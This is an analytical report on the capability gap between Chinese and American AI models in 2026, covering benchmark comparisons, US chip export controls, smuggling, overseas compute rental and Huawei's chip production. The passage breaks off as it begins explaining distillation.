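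This reply rules out picking tests afterward to embarrass DeepSeek, but the choice of tests could still have favored subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. An earlier evaluation by CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed American models, even older ones, at hacking and programming tasks.

But people outside the government have found similar gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. V4 Pro also scores level with GPT-5 on the ECI, which does not depend on CAISI's findings. The eight-month estimate therefore looks about right for this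 model.

The lag measured for V4 Pro is less accurate as a figure for China as a whole. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro came out, and K2.6 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 151.0 against 149.2. The 1.8-point difference is within the margin of error, but it puts K2.6 above GPT-5 and shortens the lag from 8.5 months to 5.

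Artificial Analysis's index gives shorter lags because it measures a narrower range of skills. Office-style agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of it, by scaling01's count. Developers can also train models for these tasks using public tests. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

A separate objection to CAISI's cost comparison is that it excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. DeepSeek's own results would instead support a comparison with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which cost more. CAISI's choice makes sense if V4 Pro is only about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, as its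 ability scores of 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini suggest. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek found its models behind on cost too, whereas this one found V4 Pro cheaper on most benchmarks, so the agency is evidently willing to report a result that favors a Chinese developer. The cost comparison does not affect the eight-month estimate.

### Two figures that need converting

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers and the votes are converted into chess-style ratings. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

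The percentage means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. Only the 39-point difference matters. Under the standard chess formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), voters would be expected to prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

That small edge doesn't mean the Chinese model was only days or weeks behind. Many Arena users ask questions that last year's models could answer well, so even a large difference in ability may not change many votes. Stanford HAI also cites research finding that training on Arena-style data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect such training.

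Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, this is close to a comparison of the two countries, but not an exact one.

The two averages seem inconsistent. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close. Epoch's example of an 8-point gap is the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

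Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's generous rule for deciding when a model has caught up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even though it is probably still worse. The 8-point figure doesn't allow for uncertainty in this way. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

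The remaining one-month difference is within the margin of error. Epoch's 90 percent range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at the trend rate. Releases also come in uneven jumps rather than steadily. Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of how far open models trailed in early 2026, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

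Kimi K3 started a debate over whether China had caught up. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that the model came second on another composite index and first in a contest for building web pages.

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, as the blogger scaling01 pointed out, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The blogger estimated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's ECI. The ECI score that Epoch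 later published for K3 gives the same range as the blogger's ECI estimate.

K3 was further behind at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That finding is harder to dismiss as an American verdict, because the British institute shared the work. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. In a second test, on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20.

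Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which AISI judged comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking, so a single release can evidently close a large gap in one skill.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated December 3, gives the most recent estimate of the overall lag. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its main index, so Raschka used the company's separate Progress Index, which keeps models of different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

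K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, or 52 days behind counting from October 23, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's own service.

By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Moonshot had taken at most 64 days to catch up, not the 93 days reported in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so Chinese open-weight models were about three months ahead of American ones.

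How far K3.1 Pro trails the top American models depends a good deal on when the gap is measured. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes. In late April, Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the gap at 6 points. Revisions to the index make these figures hard to compare exactly, but they suggest that a new Chinese model can nearly close the gap for a few weeks, until the next American releases widen it again.

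K3.1 Pro has done less well in real use than its index score at launch suggested. Agent Arena rates models on signs of success and failure in people's work, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall across more than 17,500 sessions, according to 问舟's 2026 article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site ITHome.

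Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched one, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November and claimed that it rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the claim is true, China's lag in early December was shorter than 93 days. But Alibaba has an obvious reason to make it, and DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro show how far a developer's own tests can differ from an outsider's.

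### What unreleased models hide

These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April 7, and then only for a limited program. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The public first got access to a model at that level on April 23, with GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic therefore probably reached this level about two months before it appeared in public scores.

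Unreleased models have little effect on a backward-looking lag. K3's level was lower, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which exceeded it, was public by March 5. Starting the count on February 24 would add only nine days to K3's lag. Leaving out unreleased models mainly understates how far Chinese developers still have to go. In July, scaling01's trend lines projected that China would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

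That forecast may turn out to be too long. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro scored higher in October than Fable 5, which scaling01 considered about as capable as Mythos Preview. But results on that index and the ECI don't always match, and Chinese models have tended to do better on Artificial Analysis's measures.

Limits on US releases can distort the figures further. If officials or developers hold back an American model for three months, the gap at that level of capability looks three months shorter, even though Chinese models are no better. The blogger scaling01 suspected that this explained part of K3's apparent success, since OpenAI and Anthropic faced legal uncertainty over releasing models that are good at hacking. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but the blogger thought American companies test theirs more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of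 their lead.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models day by day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating models within one point on its Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. Every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched the original GPT-4.

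The table below extends the comparison using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. It measures each Chinese model's lag from the release of the first American model that scored at least as high, even if an earlier one came close. The last column gives the gap in scores between each Chinese model and the best American model on the day the Chinese model was released.

| **Best Chinese model** | **Released** | **First American model to score as high** | **Lag in months** | **ECI points behind** |
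|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13.8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 | 5 |

The estimate of R1's lag is the least certain. Epoch's earlier study never found a lag below four months, and Raschka put R1 130 days behind. But *How far behind are open models?* also found the smallest gap around the time of R1. According to Stanford HAI, R1 was only 5 points behind the leading American model on Arena in February 2025. That gap implies that the American model would win about 51 percent of comparisons between the two.

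yaroslavvb's chart of Artificial Analysis's index shows the lag of open-weight models peaking near ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falling to between two and three and a half months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on tests from their own period, because tests differ widely in difficulty. By that method, V3 scored 94.1 to 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released about seven months earlier.

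Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* found that open-weight models' average lag behind closed models grew slightly, from three months and about 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in early 2026.

Chinese models trailed the frontier by fewer months in late 2026 than in early 2024, although the lag grew again during 2025. The gap in ability did not clearly shrink. DeepSeek-V2 was almost 14 months behind but only 3 points below the best American model, because the frontier had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. K3 was about four months behind and 5 points below. The frontier advanced 6 points a year before developers learned to train models that reason at length, and 14 points a year afterward, so a month of lag now means more than twice the difference in ability that it did in early 2024.

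## What chip and cloud restrictions have done to Chinese developers

Rhodium Group projects that the United States will have about six times as much AI compute as Chinese companies in 2027 if American enforcement stays as loose as it was in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. One reason is that Chinese developers have had more Nvidia chips than American officials intended. They bought some legally, got others through smugglers and rented many more in foreign data centers. They also seem to have saved their best chips for training. The restrictions have therefore probably limited the number of customers they can serve more than the quality of their models.

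### Chips that Washington allowed

The October 2022 controls set performance limits, so Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below them. One was the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a type of chip that Nvidia had been free to sell to China. It then built R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on top of V3.

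BIS banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads from memory slightly faster. This made it a poor chip for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, but a good one for serving users, which depends more on memory because the chip has to read much of the model again for each new token.

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Security experts and former officials called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, according to Phenomenal World (2025). When the administration had asked for ideas about its AI strategy in March, no major technology company had proposed giving China leading American AI hardware. After the administration allowed H20 sales again, Chinese companies largely shunned the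 chip.

The January 2026 rule opened the way for a far better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with less than 21,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 has about 15,800 units and 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies easily. Exporters have to meet several conditions:

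- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter has to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

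This policy did not cover Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A company that applied for H200s had some chance of approval if the chips were for Shanghai, but could expect a refusal if they were for a data center it owned in Malaysia.

Access to licensed H200s can't account for the Chinese models of mid-2026, because the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3.

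### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has one of the larger estimates. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

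The public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan.

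The mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of a server full of AI chips and far more than an ordinary one costs. The average price jumped in 2026, when few licensed H200s had entered mainland China.

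Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The public figures therefore support only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which also relies on private sources. The firm sells its supply-chain data, so it has some interest in advertising a striking result. Still, 220,000 chips would be enough to train several frontier models.

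The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's largest customers. According to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce later paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

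In late 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Anyone who applies for a license to supply them should expect a refusal.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies would divert chips but did not claim they had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation of the company, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

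The case is therefore weak evidence of how many chips reached China. It is better evidence about enforcement, since about two years passed between the first suspicions and the blacklisting. The case could also depend on whether the chips stayed in Malaysia, because sending restricted chips to China without a license was illegal, but letting Chinese customers use them in Malaysia generally wasn't.

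### Renting chips abroad

BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network did not count as an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This left a large gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy an H100, but the company could rent thousands of them from a Malaysian firm without a license.

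Chinese companies made wide use of data centers abroad. According to TechSpot, Alibaba and ByteDance moved AI training to Southeast Asian data centers that foreign companies owned and ran. A Singapore data center executive called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and wanted to obey the rules. The Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips, from the generation after the H100 and H200, in an Indonesian data center, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The US House of Representatives passed the bill of the same name by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to cloud computing, but it had not become law when Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July.

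Accounts conflict on how Moonshot trained K3. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, had supplied a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, which its sources identified as H200s. Alibaba denied they were H200s but did not deny the deal, according to The Next Web. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, Tom's Hardware reported. Three people familiar with the matter also said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips, according to OODA Loop.

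These accounts could all be partly true, because a developer can run different stages of training in different places. They differ most on whether anyone broke the law. Renting GB300s in Thailand was apparently legal, but buying them was not. If the Alibaba cluster consisted of H200s, they can't have come from the licensed deliveries that began in August, so they were either outside mainland China or inside it without a license.

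All the accounts agree that Moonshot used Nvidia chips. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* concluded that China's leading AI companies still depend on Western hardware despite the national push for self-sufficiency. K3 is therefore better evidence that the controls left Chinese developers a way to get enough American chips for a model near the frontier than that they can do without those chips, for which it is poor evidence.

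Soon afterward, BIS began to study how Chinese companies rent chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the review to K3.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this gap. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS published the rule but said the National Security Council and the Treasury had drafted it and directed the work. Their role is unusual for a technical export rule, and it fits the reports that Bessent had lost patience with Commerce over Megaspeed.

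An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a license. Data centers that were already serving them before November 19, 2026 have until February 17, 2027 to get one. If they continue without a license, they risk being unable to obtain more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications, rather than the presumption of denial that applies to most advanced chips for China.

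The second part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

Twelve million units of TPP equals about 760 Nvidia H100s. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each chip has a TPP of about 15,832. For Blackwell chips, 4-bit operations give the highest TPP, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists their speeds.

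| **Chip** | **Speed × bits** | **TPP per chip** | **Chips within the threshold** |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 9,000 × 4 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 222 |

A frontier developer could do little training with so few chips. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model that needs 10^26 operations, the size at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have started to control closed models. A cluster of 20,000 H200s, like the one that Alibaba reportedly supplied, would take about five months and has 26 times the computing power of the 757-H100 threshold. That threshold would even cover a foreign cluster the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3, which is small by 2026 standards.

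The threshold limits inference less than training. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but about 43 percent more memory bandwidth, so a data center can serve more users while staying under the limit by choosing chips with faster memory. A developer can also divide its customers among many small data centers, while training works much better in one place.

BIS tried to prevent developers from splitting up a large training run. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined total of "linked" data centers, meaning facilities that share work over a network. A Chinese company could probably still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected firms for inference, but if it linked those chips to train a model, the threshold would apply to their total.

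Other gaps remain. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for each user, and outsiders could find it hard to check that a rented chip is used only for such systems. Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies can also still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country.

Early reactions suggest that suppliers take the rule and the Megaspeed scandal seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for some data centers. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It is too early to say how much of this compute Chinese developers would have used, or whether they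 will find replacements elsewhere.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how much two opposite policies would change the compute gap by 2030. It measured the gap by dividing all the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump treats compute as something to trade with China. Chinese companies may rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then shrinks. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress police remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. This doubles the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold.

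What happens after that depends mainly on how quickly China increases its own chip production. The table gives each gap, followed by the amount of Chinese compute for every 100 units in the United States:

| **US policy** | **2027** | **2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly** | **2030, if it grows quickly** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (14) | 5 times (20) | 3 times (33) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8) | 17 times (6) | 5 times (20) |

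Doubling the gap sounds like a large American gain, but it means that Chinese companies have half as much compute as they would otherwise have had. By 2030, access to American chips is worth about 14 units to them if their own industry grows slowly and 13 if it grows quickly. Fast growth in Chinese production adds about the same amount. So on these figures, a successful Chinese chip industry would make up for the loss of nearly everything that strict enforcement took away, but only by the end of the decade. (These subtractions assume that American compute grows equally fast in both scenarios.)

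Under the transactional policy, the gap in 2027 is slightly wider than Rhodium Group's starting point of six times, probably because both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rental. A bargain over rented compute has little value if Chinese companies can get the same chips without it.

Rhodium Group thinks muddled policy is more likely than either scenario, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Policy at the end of 2026 looks muddled in this way. Washington has restricted rental and blacklisted Megaspeed, but January's H200 licensing policy remains in place, and case-by-case review would let officials approve Chinese rental from American cloud companies if they wanted a deal. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes'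 *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The ratio is a rough guide to advantage in AI. It leaves out American companies' data centers abroad, which makes the American lead look smaller than it is. It also counts chips that run search engines and chatbots along with those that train new models. A large lead in compute has not so far produced an equally large lead in models. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August report from the same firm, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged that the G7 countries and their partners dominated chips and cloud computing but were only level with China in AI models.

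### Did the controls build Huawei?

Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in May 2025 that export controls gave Chinese chip companies "the spirit, and government support accelerated their development" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Cipher Brief makes a similar argument, though it acknowledges that the controls gave the United States more time.

US controls should affect Huawei in two opposite ways. Limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have, but limits on chipmaking equipment, memory and foreign factories make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Whether the controls as a whole have sped up China's self-reliance depends on whether a lack of customers or a lack of production holds Huawei back more.

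Huawei's chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also says the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei began selling in 2026, is less powerful than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Huawei makes up for its slower chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with about a third of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's B200. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the system outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses four times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so power is less of a problem than chip supply. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips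 per system as Nvidia and can't make enough of them.

Production seems to be the tighter limit. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, averaged several estimates of Huawei's 2026 output and got the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it has to repeat some steps on older machines. This takes longer and spoils more chips. Analysts believe that TSMC in Taiwan made many of the processors inside the 910C for a customer that hid Huawei's involvement. If so, Huawei's early output overstates what Chinese factories could do alone. The November rule makes similar arrangements harder by tightening the checks that foreign factories must run on chip designers.

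Memory is the other bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips and sits right beside the processor. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. A CloudMatrix system has 384 910C processors with eight stacks each, so it needs 3,072 stacks, compared with 576 in Nvidia's 72-chip system. Building systems from many weak chips therefore uses up scarce memory faster. China's main hope for a domestic supply is CXMT, a memory company that raised $8.6 billion in a stock market listing, according to Asia Tech Review. If CXMT learns to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, China could move toward the fast-growth column of Rhodium Group's table.

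These limits weaken Huang's argument in the short run. When a company already sells nearly everything it can make, extra customers don't increase its output much. They matter more over several years, because reliable demand gives investors a reason to pay for new factories and developers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. The controls have probably helped Huawei in this way.

In early November, the Chinese government was holding up H200s in Hong Kong equal to roughly one and a half times Huawei's estimated output for the whole year. Beijing was willing to leave its developers short of chips that Washington had approved, so American refusals to sell chips can't be the only thing driving China's self-reliance.

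A defender of Huang's view could reply that Beijing learned this caution from the controls. Washington cut off Chinese companies in 2022 and could withdraw its 2026 offer too, so Beijing has good reason to distrust it. This is plausible, so Beijing's refusal of the H200 doesn't show how it would have acted if the controls had never existed.

### What China would have done without the controls

The Chinese government had the money, the motive and a leading company to develop domestic AI chips before Washington restricted AI chip sales to the whole country in October 2022. China was already subsidizing its chipmakers. The United States nearly ruined the telecoms company ZTE with a temporary sales ban in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Huawei launched its first Ascend processor for AI training that same year, when Chinese companies could still buy any Nvidia chip.

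Without the 2022 controls, Beijing would probably have kept subsidizing chipmakers, and state-owned companies would have bought some Huawei processors out of duty. Private developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would have had little reason to buy them, because Nvidia's chips were faster and their own engineers already knew Nvidia's software. Huawei would have had fewer demanding customers to find faults in its products, so its software would probably be worse today.

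Without the controls, Chinese developers would also have had far more compute. They could have bought the newest chips directly and built large clusters at home, without paying smugglers or renting computing power abroad. The jump in the mainland price of H200 servers shows how much demand is unmet. Chinese models would likely have been stronger from 2023 to 2026, and the Chinese chip industry weaker afterward. Supporters and opponents of the controls can both accept that description, but they disagree about which years matter more.

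American Action Forum, a center-right US think tank, points out that the controls also burden American companies, which pay to comply with them and may lose customers to foreign suppliers whose governments are less strict.

Another way to judge the controls is to compare Chinese compute with American compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy in which the United States slows China's access to compute and increases its own. By this standard, the controls can succeed even if Chinese compute grows every year, as long as American compute grows faster. But the gap depends on American data centers, power plants and factories as well as on enforcement, so a wide gap is not enough to show that the controls work.

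### Training and serving users

Restrictions affect training and inference differently because a developer can choose how to use its best chips. A company with 20,000 good chips and a promising model can use nearly all the chips for training. It will then have a strong model but too little capacity to serve it to customers.

Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve K3. Tom's Hardware reported that the company recommended at least 64 H20s to run a single copy of the model and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Publishing the weights let other companies serve K3, but when they do, Moonshot loses some of the revenue it could spend on more chips.

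This helps explain how a sixfold gap in compute can coexist with a lag of a few months. Benchmarks measure the finished model, not the customers its developer turned away or the experiments it lacked the compute to run. The shortage of experiments may matter more in the long run, because researchers use them to find better training methods. A fast follower can partly avoid this problem, but it would need to run more experiments to take the lead.

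Chinese chips are also a better substitute for inference than for training. According to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*, the Ascend 950DT has number formats designed for efficient inference, while the H200 has more mature software. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still trying to use Huawei for inference. Reliability matters more in training because one faulty chip or connection can interrupt thousands of other chips, whereas a failure during inference may spoil only one answer.

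The Chinese government also treats training and inference differently. It allows limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips for training and steers inference toward domestic processors. This policy makes good use of scarce foreign chips and reserves a large market for Huawei. If more people use AI every year, inference alone could support a big Chinese chip industry, even if developers kept training on Nvidia chips.

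The November rule should push developers further in this direction. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may now train at home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Under the rule's threshold, they could still use a few hundred Blackwell chips in each of several countries, which is enough to serve many users but not to train a frontier model. For training, they would depend on whatever chips they can get in mainland China, whether Huawei's, smuggled ones or the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

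The division between training and inference is becoming less clear, though. In reinforcement learning, which Moonshot relied on heavily for K3.1 Pro, the model generates many attempts at each task, and that is a form of inference. A developer could generate the attempts on weaker or scattered chips and send only the results to its best cluster. As this kind of training becomes more important, controls aimed at large clusters of fast chips may hold back less of the work.

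Moonshot and its competitors trained all the Chinese models available by early December 2026 before the November rule took effect, so those models cannot show how much the rule hurts. Moonshot's next major model, K4, may provide early evidence. According to OODA Loop, two people told reporters that the company was looking for more Blackwell chips to prepare for K4.

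## Whether withholding models keeps rivals from catching up

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can still benefit from American models. It can train its own model on their outputs or use them as tools, for instance to write the software for its next training run. Knowing that a new model exists also helps, because a developer that knows an ability is within reach can spend scarce compute on it with more confidence. An American company that withholds a model prevents rivals from copying or using it, but does much less to hide that the ability is possible, especially if it announces what it is withholding.

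Access to a closed model as a tool is the easiest kind of help to cut off, since the developer can close the account. American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that military researchers had used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defenses, aimed at Taiwan. But Chinese companies now have their own capable programming models, so losing access to Claude would slow their engineers rather than stop them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

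### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the student to produce the good ones, token by token. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers.

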